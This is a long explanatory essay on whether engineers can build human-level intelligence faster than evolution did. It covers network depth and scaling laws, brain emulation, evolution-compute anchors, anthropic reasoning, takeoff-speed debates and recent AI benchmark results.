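In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and observing the results. Its networks usually had two to five layers, because adding more had brought little benefit. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained much deeper ones to control simulated robots. Their method trains a critic network to estimate how likely an action is to lead to a given goal, and an actor network to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The robots had to explore from scratch, without demonstrations.

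Networks of up to 64 layers scored two to five times as high as four-layer networks at handling objects, over 20 times as high in long mazes and over 50 times as high on some tasks with a humanoid robot. The last gain is so large partly because the four-layer networks scored very low. The score counts how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spends near its goal, so they must have managed 20 steps or fewer on those tasks.

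The change in behaviour is better evidence. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked with 16. In a maze blocked by a wall, a 64-layer network struggled, while a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall. Performance often jumped at a particular depth, such as 8 layers for one task and 64 for another. An engineer who tested only up to 32 layers on the second task could reasonably have concluded that depth didn't matter.

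Wang and colleagues achieved these gains by combining depth with shortcuts and a method of keeping signals at a steady size, and by using far more simulated experience than older work. In one experiment, a deep and a shallow network learned from the same experience, collected by a third network. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was also deep. When the collector was shallow and had explored little, both learners did badly.

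With several older learning methods, extra layers either did not improve performance or made it worse. Extra layers also helped little when the network learned from a fixed set of recordings instead of its own exploration. Even in the successful experiments, the actor's training became unstable at 1,024 layers, so the researchers kept the actor at 512 layers and used 1,024 only for the critic.

### Depth and width in language models

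Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Most are transformers, networks in which each layer combines information from different positions in the text. Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, compared 30 transformers and found that a 64-layer model with 6.4 billion parameters predicted text worse than a 32-layer model with 6.9 billion. The comparison slightly favours the shallower model because it had more parameters. They estimate that the best depth grows as the 0.12 power of training compute and the best width as the 0.34 power, so a thousandfold increase in compute would call for about 2.3 times the depth and 10 times the width.

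Extra layers may help so little because they mostly repeat the same kind of work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the error due to limited depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and suggests that similar layers reduce error by averaging rather than by building on one another's results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise finds that larger models spread the same pattern of computation over more layers.

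These results depend on how engineers train the models. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which adjusting the training method for depth made deep models more efficient. Engineers also cannot infer the best depth for a language model from the best depth for a robot controller, so they have to find it separately for each kind of system.

### Changing the connections

In their original form, shortcuts carry a single stream of signals through a deep network. A newer design, hyper-connections, uses several parallel streams and lets the network learn how to mix them at each layer. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that hyper-connections improved performance but made a model with 27 billion parameters unstable during training.

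Small effects multiply over many layers. If each layer amplified a signal by 10 per cent, the signal would be about 3,000 times as strong after 84 layers (1.1⁸⁴ ≈ 3,000). Xie and colleagues measured peaks of about that size in their model. They fixed the problem by restricting the mixing at each layer to a table of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing cannot amplify the signal over any number of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a later series of large models that uses this design.

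A new pattern of connections is easy to specify, but making this one train reliably took a mathematical restriction and additional engineering. With four streams, the chips have to read about ten times as much data from memory to maintain the shortcuts. Xie and colleagues rewrote the software to reduce this load, and the final design took 6.7 per cent longer to train.

### A scaling law and what it predicts

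Biologists can only compare the brains that evolution produced, whereas engineers can train hundreds of networks of different sizes and measure the effect of size directly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. No model can get a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. Training takes about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOPs).

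In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, with ten times the compute, engineers should make models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. For the next two years, engineers could set both numbers but mostly increased model size. Hoffmann and colleagues then corrected this advice, finding that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks.

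Hoffmann and colleagues had also fitted their formula incorrectly, because their fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found this by reconstructing 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitting the formula. The original numbers implied that a model needs about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20 per parameter. The refitted formula gives about 20, in agreement with two other methods in the original paper.

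Suppose an engineer has a model with one billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, and increases both numbers a thousandfold. Training then takes a million times as much compute, because compute grows with the product of the two numbers. In the original fit, α is 0.3392 and β is 0.2849, so the error due to size falls by a factor of 1,000^0.3392, or about 10, and the error due to data falls by a factor of 1,000^0.2849, or about 7. In the corrected fit, the factors are about 11 and 12.5.

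| | Original fit: before | Original fit: after | Corrected fit: before | Corrected fit: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to limited size | 0.360 | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.032 |
| Error due to limited data | 0.477 | 0.067 | 0.356 | 0.028 |
| Floor | 1.693 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total loss | 2.53 | 1.79 | 2.53 | 1.88 |

A model with a loss of 2.53 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 12.5 equally likely tokens (e^2.53). The larger model would be choosing among 6 or 6.5. The formula does not predict which new abilities, if any, this improvement would bring.

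The result is also an extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits the original runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further they are from those. Even the best balance between model size and data may depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' figures imply a model of 40 billion parameters for one dataset and 73 billion for another. The team used different methods for the two datasets, so the faulty fit may account for part of the gap.

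Training on twenty tokens per parameter is best only if the goal is the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now train some models on far more data than this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

### Knowing which setting to change

OpenAI's GPT-5 departed from the pattern of ever-larger training runs. Each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and continuing the trend would have required 10²⁷ FLOPs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5's.

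Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had typically used about a hundred times as much compute as post-training, the later stage that improves how the model performs tasks. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods that taught models to reason through problems at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a model trained with these methods could perform as well with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more time, data and experimental compute than it had.

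Making models larger still improved them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a newsletter article, uses Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should have gained from ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, and concludes that it gained at least that much. But spending the same money on post-training helped more. Epoch AI expected post-training to become expensive too, so it thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

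A designer can change any of these settings but may not know which one to change. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. At $200 million per training run, Epoch AI's illustrative figure for GPT-4.5's pre-training, testing them all would cost $20 trillion. Engineers instead experiment on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. This works when performance changes smoothly with size, but it can fail when performance jumps, as it did in the robot experiments.

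Much of the compute used to build a model goes to searching for a good design. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports, from press coverage, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to running models for users. Evolution also involves a large search, in which nearly all variants die out. But a designer can use a small model to gather evidence about a large one, whereas selection can favour a larger brain only once it exists.

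### Data, power and communication

Increasing Chinchilla's parameter count and training data a thousandfold would give 70 trillion parameters and 1.4 quadrillion training tokens. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable public text written by people amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, about a fifth of what would be needed. Models can generate more text, and programs can learn from simulated tasks, but Epoch AI lists good training environments as another possible bottleneck.

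Training would take about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOPs. A data centre that gets 3 × 10¹¹ operations from each joule of electricity, roughly what chips of the early 2020s achieve in practice, would use 2 × 10¹⁸ joules for the run. Over 100 days, that is about 230 gigawatts, close to half the average electricity consumption of the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the figure, but an engineer cannot obtain a thousandfold increase just by changing a setting.

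Engineers also have to divide a large model among many chips that must exchange results, a problem similar to the one brains have with long axons. Hyper-connections with four streams quadruple the data passed between groups of chips holding successive layers, so a better pattern of connections can leave expensive hardware idle.

GPT-4.5 needed more compute than OpenAI had in any one cluster, so the company trained it across several. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, who explained this and named fault tolerance as the main requirement for the next tenfold increase. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a system of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes, so a training run lasting months would never finish without a way to continue after failures.

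### Copying a mouse brain and enlarging it

An engineer who does not know what to build could, in principle, copy a mouse's brain in software and then enlarge it, because feeding and birth would not limit its size. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides copying a brain into recording its activity, mapping its structure and simulating it on a computer.

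Simulation has advanced most in scale. In 2025 a team led by Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle and Tadashi Yamazaki in Japan simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). It represents each neuron as a branching tree of compartments and calculates the voltage and ion flow in each compartment. One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to the blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

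The model is smaller than a real mouse cortex, which has about 14 million neurons, and has only about 2,600 synapses per neuron, while the estimate for the mouse is closer to 10,000. GeekWire reports that the team built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and of connections between regions. These do not list every synapse in one brain, so the model's wiring is not that of any individual animal. The Allen Institute shows the model in a resting state, which does not test whether it could see, learn or find food. Yamazaki told GEN that it was "only the first step".

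A faithful copy of a brain would need a connectome, a map of every neuron and synapse. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the work took more than 150 scientists seven years and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. A mouse's brain is roughly 450 cubic millimetres, so a complete map at the same resolution would need about 700 petabytes.

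The largest complete maps of neural wiring are of fruit flies. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of one male. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, and more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. A mouse has about 450 times as many neurons. Scientists once traced the wiring of a worm with some 300 neurons by hand. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct its errors.

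Even a complete map of where the synapses are would not show exactly how strong each one is, how it changes with experience or how hormones and other chemicals alter the whole circuit. The MICrONS team addressed part of this by recording the neurons' activity while the mouse watched videos, before slicing up the tissue. The worm's map is far simpler, but it was not enough by itself for anyone to reproduce the worm's behaviour in software.

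The connectome used to make a working copy of a mouse's brain would not show how to enlarge it. A connectome lists only the connections between existing neurons, so an engineer who added a thousand times as many would need rules for connecting the new ones. An embryo follows such rules as it grows, but the connectome records only their result.

The enlarged brain would also have to learn. If computing time rose in proportion to the number of neurons, and Fugaku had enough memory, simulating a cortex with as many neurons as a human's would take about 14 hours for each second of activity. Simulating one year of experience would take about 51,000 years. An engineer would need a much faster computer or a much simpler model, and to simplify the model safely, the engineer would have to know which details of a neuron matter for intelligence.

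## How much of evolution's time a designer could save

The last common ancestor of mice and humans lived about 90 million years ago. If a generation lasted five years on average, 18 million generations separate that animal from us. If a designer needed just as many rounds of testing, one after another, but could finish each in an hour, the work would take about 2,050 years. That is more than 40,000 times faster than evolution but still much too slow, so the designer would also have to use far fewer rounds. The number of rounds a designer could skip depends on why evolution needed so many.

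### Where the time went

At least four things slowed evolution down: the length of a generation, the wait for useful variation, selection for traits other than intelligence, and the needs of a large-brained animal.

An engineer can test a small network in minutes, while large-brained animals take years to reach breeding age. The engineer's advantage shrinks for large systems because a full training run lasts months and a company can afford only a few at a time, whereas natural selection acts on every member of a species at once.

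An engineer can make several changes at once instead of waiting for each mutation, and can copy a good idea from one project to another, whereas a useful mutation in a bat can never reach a monkey. But someone has to think of the changes first. This is usually quicker than waiting for mutations, though how long it will take is hard to predict. Researchers had been training networks with several layers for almost thirty years when He and colleagues added the shortcuts that made a 152-layer network work.

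Selection for other traits probably took the most time. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acts on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites. Selection also has to remove the same lethal mutations each time they recur. At the rate achieved in the guppy experiments, a breeder who selected only for brain size, and never ran out of variation, could have tripled the size of our ancestors' brains in less than 0.1 per cent of the generations it actually took. A designer has the same advantage if they can measure what they want, but otherwise they will get a system that is good at their test instead.

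The needs of a large-brained animal, such as food and a protected childhood, do not apply to a computer.

Nobody can divide the 90 million years among these causes, because they overlap. Slow growth, for example, both lengthens generations and weakens selection for larger brains.

### Running evolution again on a computer

A designer with no idea how to build a mind could fall back on evolution itself, by simulating a population of brains and breeding from the best. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing this would take. They began with the first nervous systems, since an engineer does not have to reinvent the cell, and counted neurons instead of animals, because testing each candidate brain would take most of the computing. Their inputs were:

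- **Neurons:** 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as many as a fruit fly has, make 10²⁴. They raised this to 10²⁵ to include all other animals.
- **Speed:** to fit a billion years into one, the simulation must run 10⁹ times faster than life.
- **Computing per neuron:** a very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS. A model that calculates the flow of ions takes 1.2 million, and representing the neuron's branches multiplies that by another 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat many neurons together might need only a hundredth or a thousandth as much as the simple one.

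They concluded that the computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS. The upper figure follows from the inputs (10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁴), but the lower one is a thousand times smaller than the inputs imply. The least demanding model they mention takes about 1 FLOPS per neuron, which gives 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴.

The correction strengthens their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century and just reach 10³¹ FLOPS, although they wrote that a century would not be enough. Reaching 10³⁴ would take about 120 years, and 10⁴⁴ nearly 190.

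Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, as one of several ways of forecasting when AI would transform the world. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. She took the typical ancestor to be a tiny animal like a nematode worm, with a brain that performs about 10⁴ FLOPS, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOPS, which over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave this estimate, the evolution anchor, a weight of 10 per cent in her forecast.

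Shulman and Bostrom's corrected lower figure, 10³⁴ FLOPS for a year, is 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's total partly by coincidence. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra in effect assumed about a thirtieth as many neurons as Shulman and Bostrom did and allowed each neuron about 30 times as much computing. With the 1,000-FLOPS model, their total would be about 3,000 times hers.

Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a simulation needs a world as well as brains, and the extra computing depends on the kind of world. He puts the video game Minecraft at about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, so Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOPS could run 20 trillion copies at once, and worlds that simple would add little if many animals shared each one. But if every worm needed a realistic patch of soil that took 10⁸ FLOPS to simulate, the soil would take 10,000 times as much computing as the worms. A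 commenter on Sempere's post suggests that playing simple games for an enormously long time might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom expect that an artificial world designed to reward reasoning would work better than an imitation of nature. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate one but lose the speed of simulation, and Shulman and Bostrom think it might take millions of years.

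Other criticisms change the total much less. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, proposes an upper bound of 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. This sixfold reduction is tiny compared with the gaps between the estimates, which differ by factors of billions.

By far the largest uncertainty is how much of evolution's work a designer could leave out. Shulman and Bostrom admit that a more efficient search might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) "for aught we know". Applied to both ends of the corrected range, those savings give the following totals:

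| Savings from efficient search | From the low estimate | From the high estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

A laptop that performs 10¹² operations a second would finish the smallest of these in about eight hours, while the largest is beyond any foreseeable computer. The estimate shows that copying evolution step by step is hopeless, but it is almost no guide to how hard it would be to evolve intelligence efficiently.

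### Only the stretch from mouse to human

Most of that computing simulates insects and worms that were never our ancestors. A narrower calculation starts from the common ancestor of mice and humans and follows one lineage. Suppose that lineage contained 100,000 animals at any time, with a billion neurons each, about 13 times as many as a mouse. At 1,000 FLOPS per neuron, simulating them takes 10⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10¹⁷ FLOPS. Ninety million years is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ seconds, so the total is about 3 × 10³² FLOP.

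Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs that outsiders had been able to estimate by 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulation would need roughly 600,000 times as much. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the computing available for training has grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 600,000-fold increase would take about ten years, but electricity supply would probably become the limit before then. On chips as efficient as those of the early 2020s, running the simulation over 100 days would take about 30 times the world's average electricity output.

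These figures are only illustrative. A lineage of ten million animals would need a hundred times as much computation, and the ion-flow model of a neuron would need 1,200 times as much. The designer would also have to supply the starting brain, the rules by which genes build it, and a world for the animals to live in. But even this crude estimate is nine orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor, so the computation required depends heavily on where the designer starts.

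### Whether a second run would succeed

All these estimates assume that evolution would produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom consider both the possibility that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and the possibility that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. We would find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved in either case (an observation selection effect), and philosophers disagree about what to infer from that.

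One approach, the self-sampling assumption, is to reason as if you were a random member of the group of all observers like you. Every such observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding yourself on one is not evidence about how often intelligence evolves. Another approach adds the self-indication assumption, that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers, so this approach makes it practically certain that intelligence evolves easily.

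Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely under the self-sampling assumption alone, but tails is a hundred times as likely if you add the self-indication assumption. If you then find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101 under the self-sampling assumption alone and one half under both assumptions.

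The self-indication assumption would save the evolutionary argument, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Someone who accepted the assumption would still bet heavily that intelligence evolves easily, even if all the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom leave the dispute open and look for evidence that is useful even under the self-sampling assumption.

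Clever animals outside our ancestry are evidence of how easily intelligence can evolve. Our existence guarantees that our ancestors evolved every ability that led to us, but it does not require octopuses or crows to be clever. Our last common ancestor with the octopus lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. If getting from a simple nervous system to such abilities took extraordinary luck, we would not expect it to have happened several times on one planet.

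In a set of slides, Shulman lists three ways to read this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems. The last step, from something like a chimpanzee or crow to a human, may be very unlikely. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by chance, have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes depend on a similar shared inheritance. They evolved in many lineages, but all use the same family of light-sensitive proteins, which the common ancestor already had.

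The octopus may also have a kind of intelligence that cannot grow much further, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but cannot be extended to other tasks. The absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans have driven all their closest relatives to extinction and taken over the way of life that a second such species would need, so the first species to reach this level may always be the only one.

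The timing of evolution gives a further clue. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson studied models in which intelligence requires several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson compares these steps to locks that a burglar has to pick by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only from burglars who succeeded, even a lock that normally takes a million years to pick will seem to have taken less than an hour. The times are spread at random across the hour, so they don't show which locks were hardest, but they do limit how many hard locks there could have been.

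If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, then among planets that complete them all, the chance of doing so within a given fraction of the habitable period is that fraction to the power *n*. Earth seems to be about four fifths of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, of planets that produced intelligence would have done so this early. With many more than seven, it would be very surprising for intelligence to have appeared on Earth this early.

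The same model applies to the stretch from mouse to human. Suppose there were seven hard steps, the last being the appearance of human intelligence, and the other six fell at random in the 4.4 billion years before it. The chance that at least one of the six fell in the last 90 million years is 1 − (1 − 90/4,400)⁶, or about 12 per cent. A long series of lucky accidents between a small mammal and a human is therefore unlikely, but a single accident is not, and the model sets no limit on how improbable it was. The most likely place for such an accident is between apes and us, since elephants and crows acquired much of what apes have.

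### The rise of humans

That last stretch took only about six million years, yet it changed ability much more than the tens of millions of years before it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this as a sign that AI could also improve very suddenly. If fairly small changes to an ape's brain led from stick tools to spacecraft, small changes to an AI system might have a comparable effect. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he proposed that each side in the debate state how much extra ability it expects from each further investment in thinking, so that evidence such as human evolution or the progress of chess programs could prove some of these predictions wrong.

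The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees, arguing in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees have no technology because selection hardly favoured the abilities it needs. An ape with a slight talent for teaching helps its group but gains few extra offspring, and the value of teaching to the group's distant descendants does not affect selection in the present. Once these abilities did increase an individual's number of offspring, they may have improved steadily, in which case the jump would reflect a late start. AI developers keep whatever makes their systems more useful, so Christiano expects neither a similar late start nor a similar jump in AI.

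Richard Ngo examined this reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, considering three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. The first is that culture suddenly becomes much more useful once an animal is good at learning from others. For example, if the chance of copying a skill correctly rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the average number of times it passes from one animal to the next doubles, from 10 to 20. The second is Christiano's, that selection did not favour culture because it takes at least two individuals to benefit from it. The third is that the necessary mental skills are complicated and take a long time to evolve. Ngo gave 40 per cent to the first, 45 to the second and 15 to the third, and called the numbers very rough.

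Ngo also doubted that AI developers will always look in the right place. They might overlook a simple improvement for years while their computers grow more powerful, so that ability jumps when somebody finds it. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that this misses Christiano's point, which is about what is being selected for, not how cleverly the selection is done. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it unusually fast. His ability in algebra jumps only because he had been studying something else.

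Ngo suggested breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation to see whether they improve gradually. Christiano's argument implies that they would, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a jump like the one humans made. Nobody can run this experiment for long enough, and breeding mice for a cognitive task over a few generations cannot settle the question. AI research gives both views some support. Developers constantly select for useful abilities, but they also spent two years making language models too large for their training data, and robot controllers stayed shallow for years before anyone showed what deeper ones could do.

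On either view, a designer who aimed at the right abilities from the start could have saved most of the time evolution took. The two views differ on whether the abilities would then arrive smoothly. Ngo's third explanation poses a more serious problem for a designer, because complicated mental skills would take work to build even if the designer knew they were needed.

### From mouse level to human level

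Yudkowsky also argues that machines may pass through the human range very quickly. As Scott Alexander explains in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a mouse is much further from a chimpanzee in neurons or evolutionary time than an average person is from Einstein, though people tend to imagine the four as roughly evenly spaced. If AI took ten years to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee, it might later go from an average person to Einstein overnight.

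Counting cortical neurons gives a less extreme result. About 8.9 doublings separate a mouse from a chimpanzee, and 1.3 separate a chimpanzee from a human. If machines took ten years to go from mouse to chimpanzee and kept doubling at the same rate, they would go from chimpanzee to human in about a year and a half.

Alexander found the argument convincing until he read data collected by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. Go programs also improved gradually for a long time, but then, within six months, AlphaGo went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating a leading champion.

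He discusses several explanations. Grace's explanation is that harmful mutations make people differ widely in ability even though their brains have nearly the same design, much as removing random parts makes some copies of a machine far worse than others. Another is that people play chess with brains that evolved for different tasks, so the weakest players play almost as badly as possible. In that case, the slow progress in chess happened on a scale that does not include mice. Computers may also combine superhuman and very poor abilities that happen to average out at a human level. Finally, humans may be so far beyond other animals that the range among people really is large compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee.

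Alexander does not settle on one speed. His examples show that the speed depends on the task, and that the difference in neuron count between two animals does not predict how long a machine will take to get from one animal's level of performance to the other's.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that fast progress can last. He mainly argues against the idea that self-improving machines will soon exceed us by as much as we exceed mice, and he allows for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. But several of his reasons also apply to progress up to the human level.

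Good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. A single slow part can also hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

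Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in points is an exponential gain in odds.

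Humans exist, so physics does not prevent intelligence from reaching our level. For the mouse-to-human argument, this answers part of Thorstad's case. It does not show how much research reaching that level would take, and his figures on drugs and chips suggest that later progress will take much more research than earlier progress.

### The designer's head start

Comparing decades of engineering with 90 million years of evolution is also unfair because engineers have advantages that evolution lacked when it began with a small mammal. Their own brains are products of evolution, and they can study other brains. They train language models on text written by people, which records the results of human thinking and thousands of years of culture.

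Human text gives a designer a large head start. At about four bytes per token, the 300 trillion tokens of usable public text take up 1.2 petabytes, 1.6 million times the capacity of the human genome. Much of that text is repetitive, but it contains explanations, arguments and solved problems that no genome holds.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope explains why evolution could not accumulate knowledge in this way. Each generation of animals learns a great deal, but most of it is lost when they die, and only their genes are certain to reach the next generation. The genome also has limited capacity, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls a "genomic bottleneck", so evolution has to compress whatever an animal knows at birth into rules for growing a brain. An artificial network usually starts with random connections, so its training has to do part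 of what evolution did for an animal as well as what the animal does by learning.

This makes it unclear what to compare a training run with. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, argues that evolution is a poor model for how people will build intelligent machines. He sees evolution as a search for a learning algorithm, which then runs in each brain during its life, and he thinks engineers will probably write that algorithm themselves. If he is right, a training run corresponds to a lifetime, and evolution's 90 million years correspond to the research done before the run.

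The head start is compatible with the claim that engineers can reach human-level intelligence sooner than evolution did, because they do have brains and libraries to learn from. But it weakens the claim that fast progress proves foresight to be a better method than blind selection, since engineers also have other advantages that evolution lacked. A fair test of foresight alone would have to exclude human examples. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go in 2017 from the rules and its own games, and beat the version that had defeated the champion by 100 games to none. But people had given it the rules, a perfect simulator and a clear definition of winning, which real environments don't supply.

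### The measured pace

Cotra forecast that effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the training methods, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating how fast training methods would improve. Cotra had based that estimate largely on one study of image recognition and described it as the part she had researched least. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, while a later version of the model, using the measured growth rates, gives 2030. That date is less certain than the faster growth because it still depends on guesses about how much computing human-level AI requires.

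Computing is only an input, and the best-known measure of AI systems' abilities is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests them. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon therefore grew 61-fold in 29 months, doubling about every five months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

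Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and this is the kind of evidence he asked for. It does not fully answer him, because computing and spending also grew exponentially over the same years, and a task that is twice as long is not twice as hard.

A second test comes closer to what animals do. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all of them. The best AI systems scored under 1 per cent when the test came out (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026). It scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own tools for managing what the system keeps in view, so part of the result depends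 on the software around the model.

With the help of human text, designers have already avoided nearly all of evolution's work for the abilities these tests measure. Even a training run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would use about two trillion times less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that such tests leave out the most important abilities. He calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, September 2026). He has argued for years that these models lack lasting memory, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world, and that even a house cat is ahead of them in these respects.

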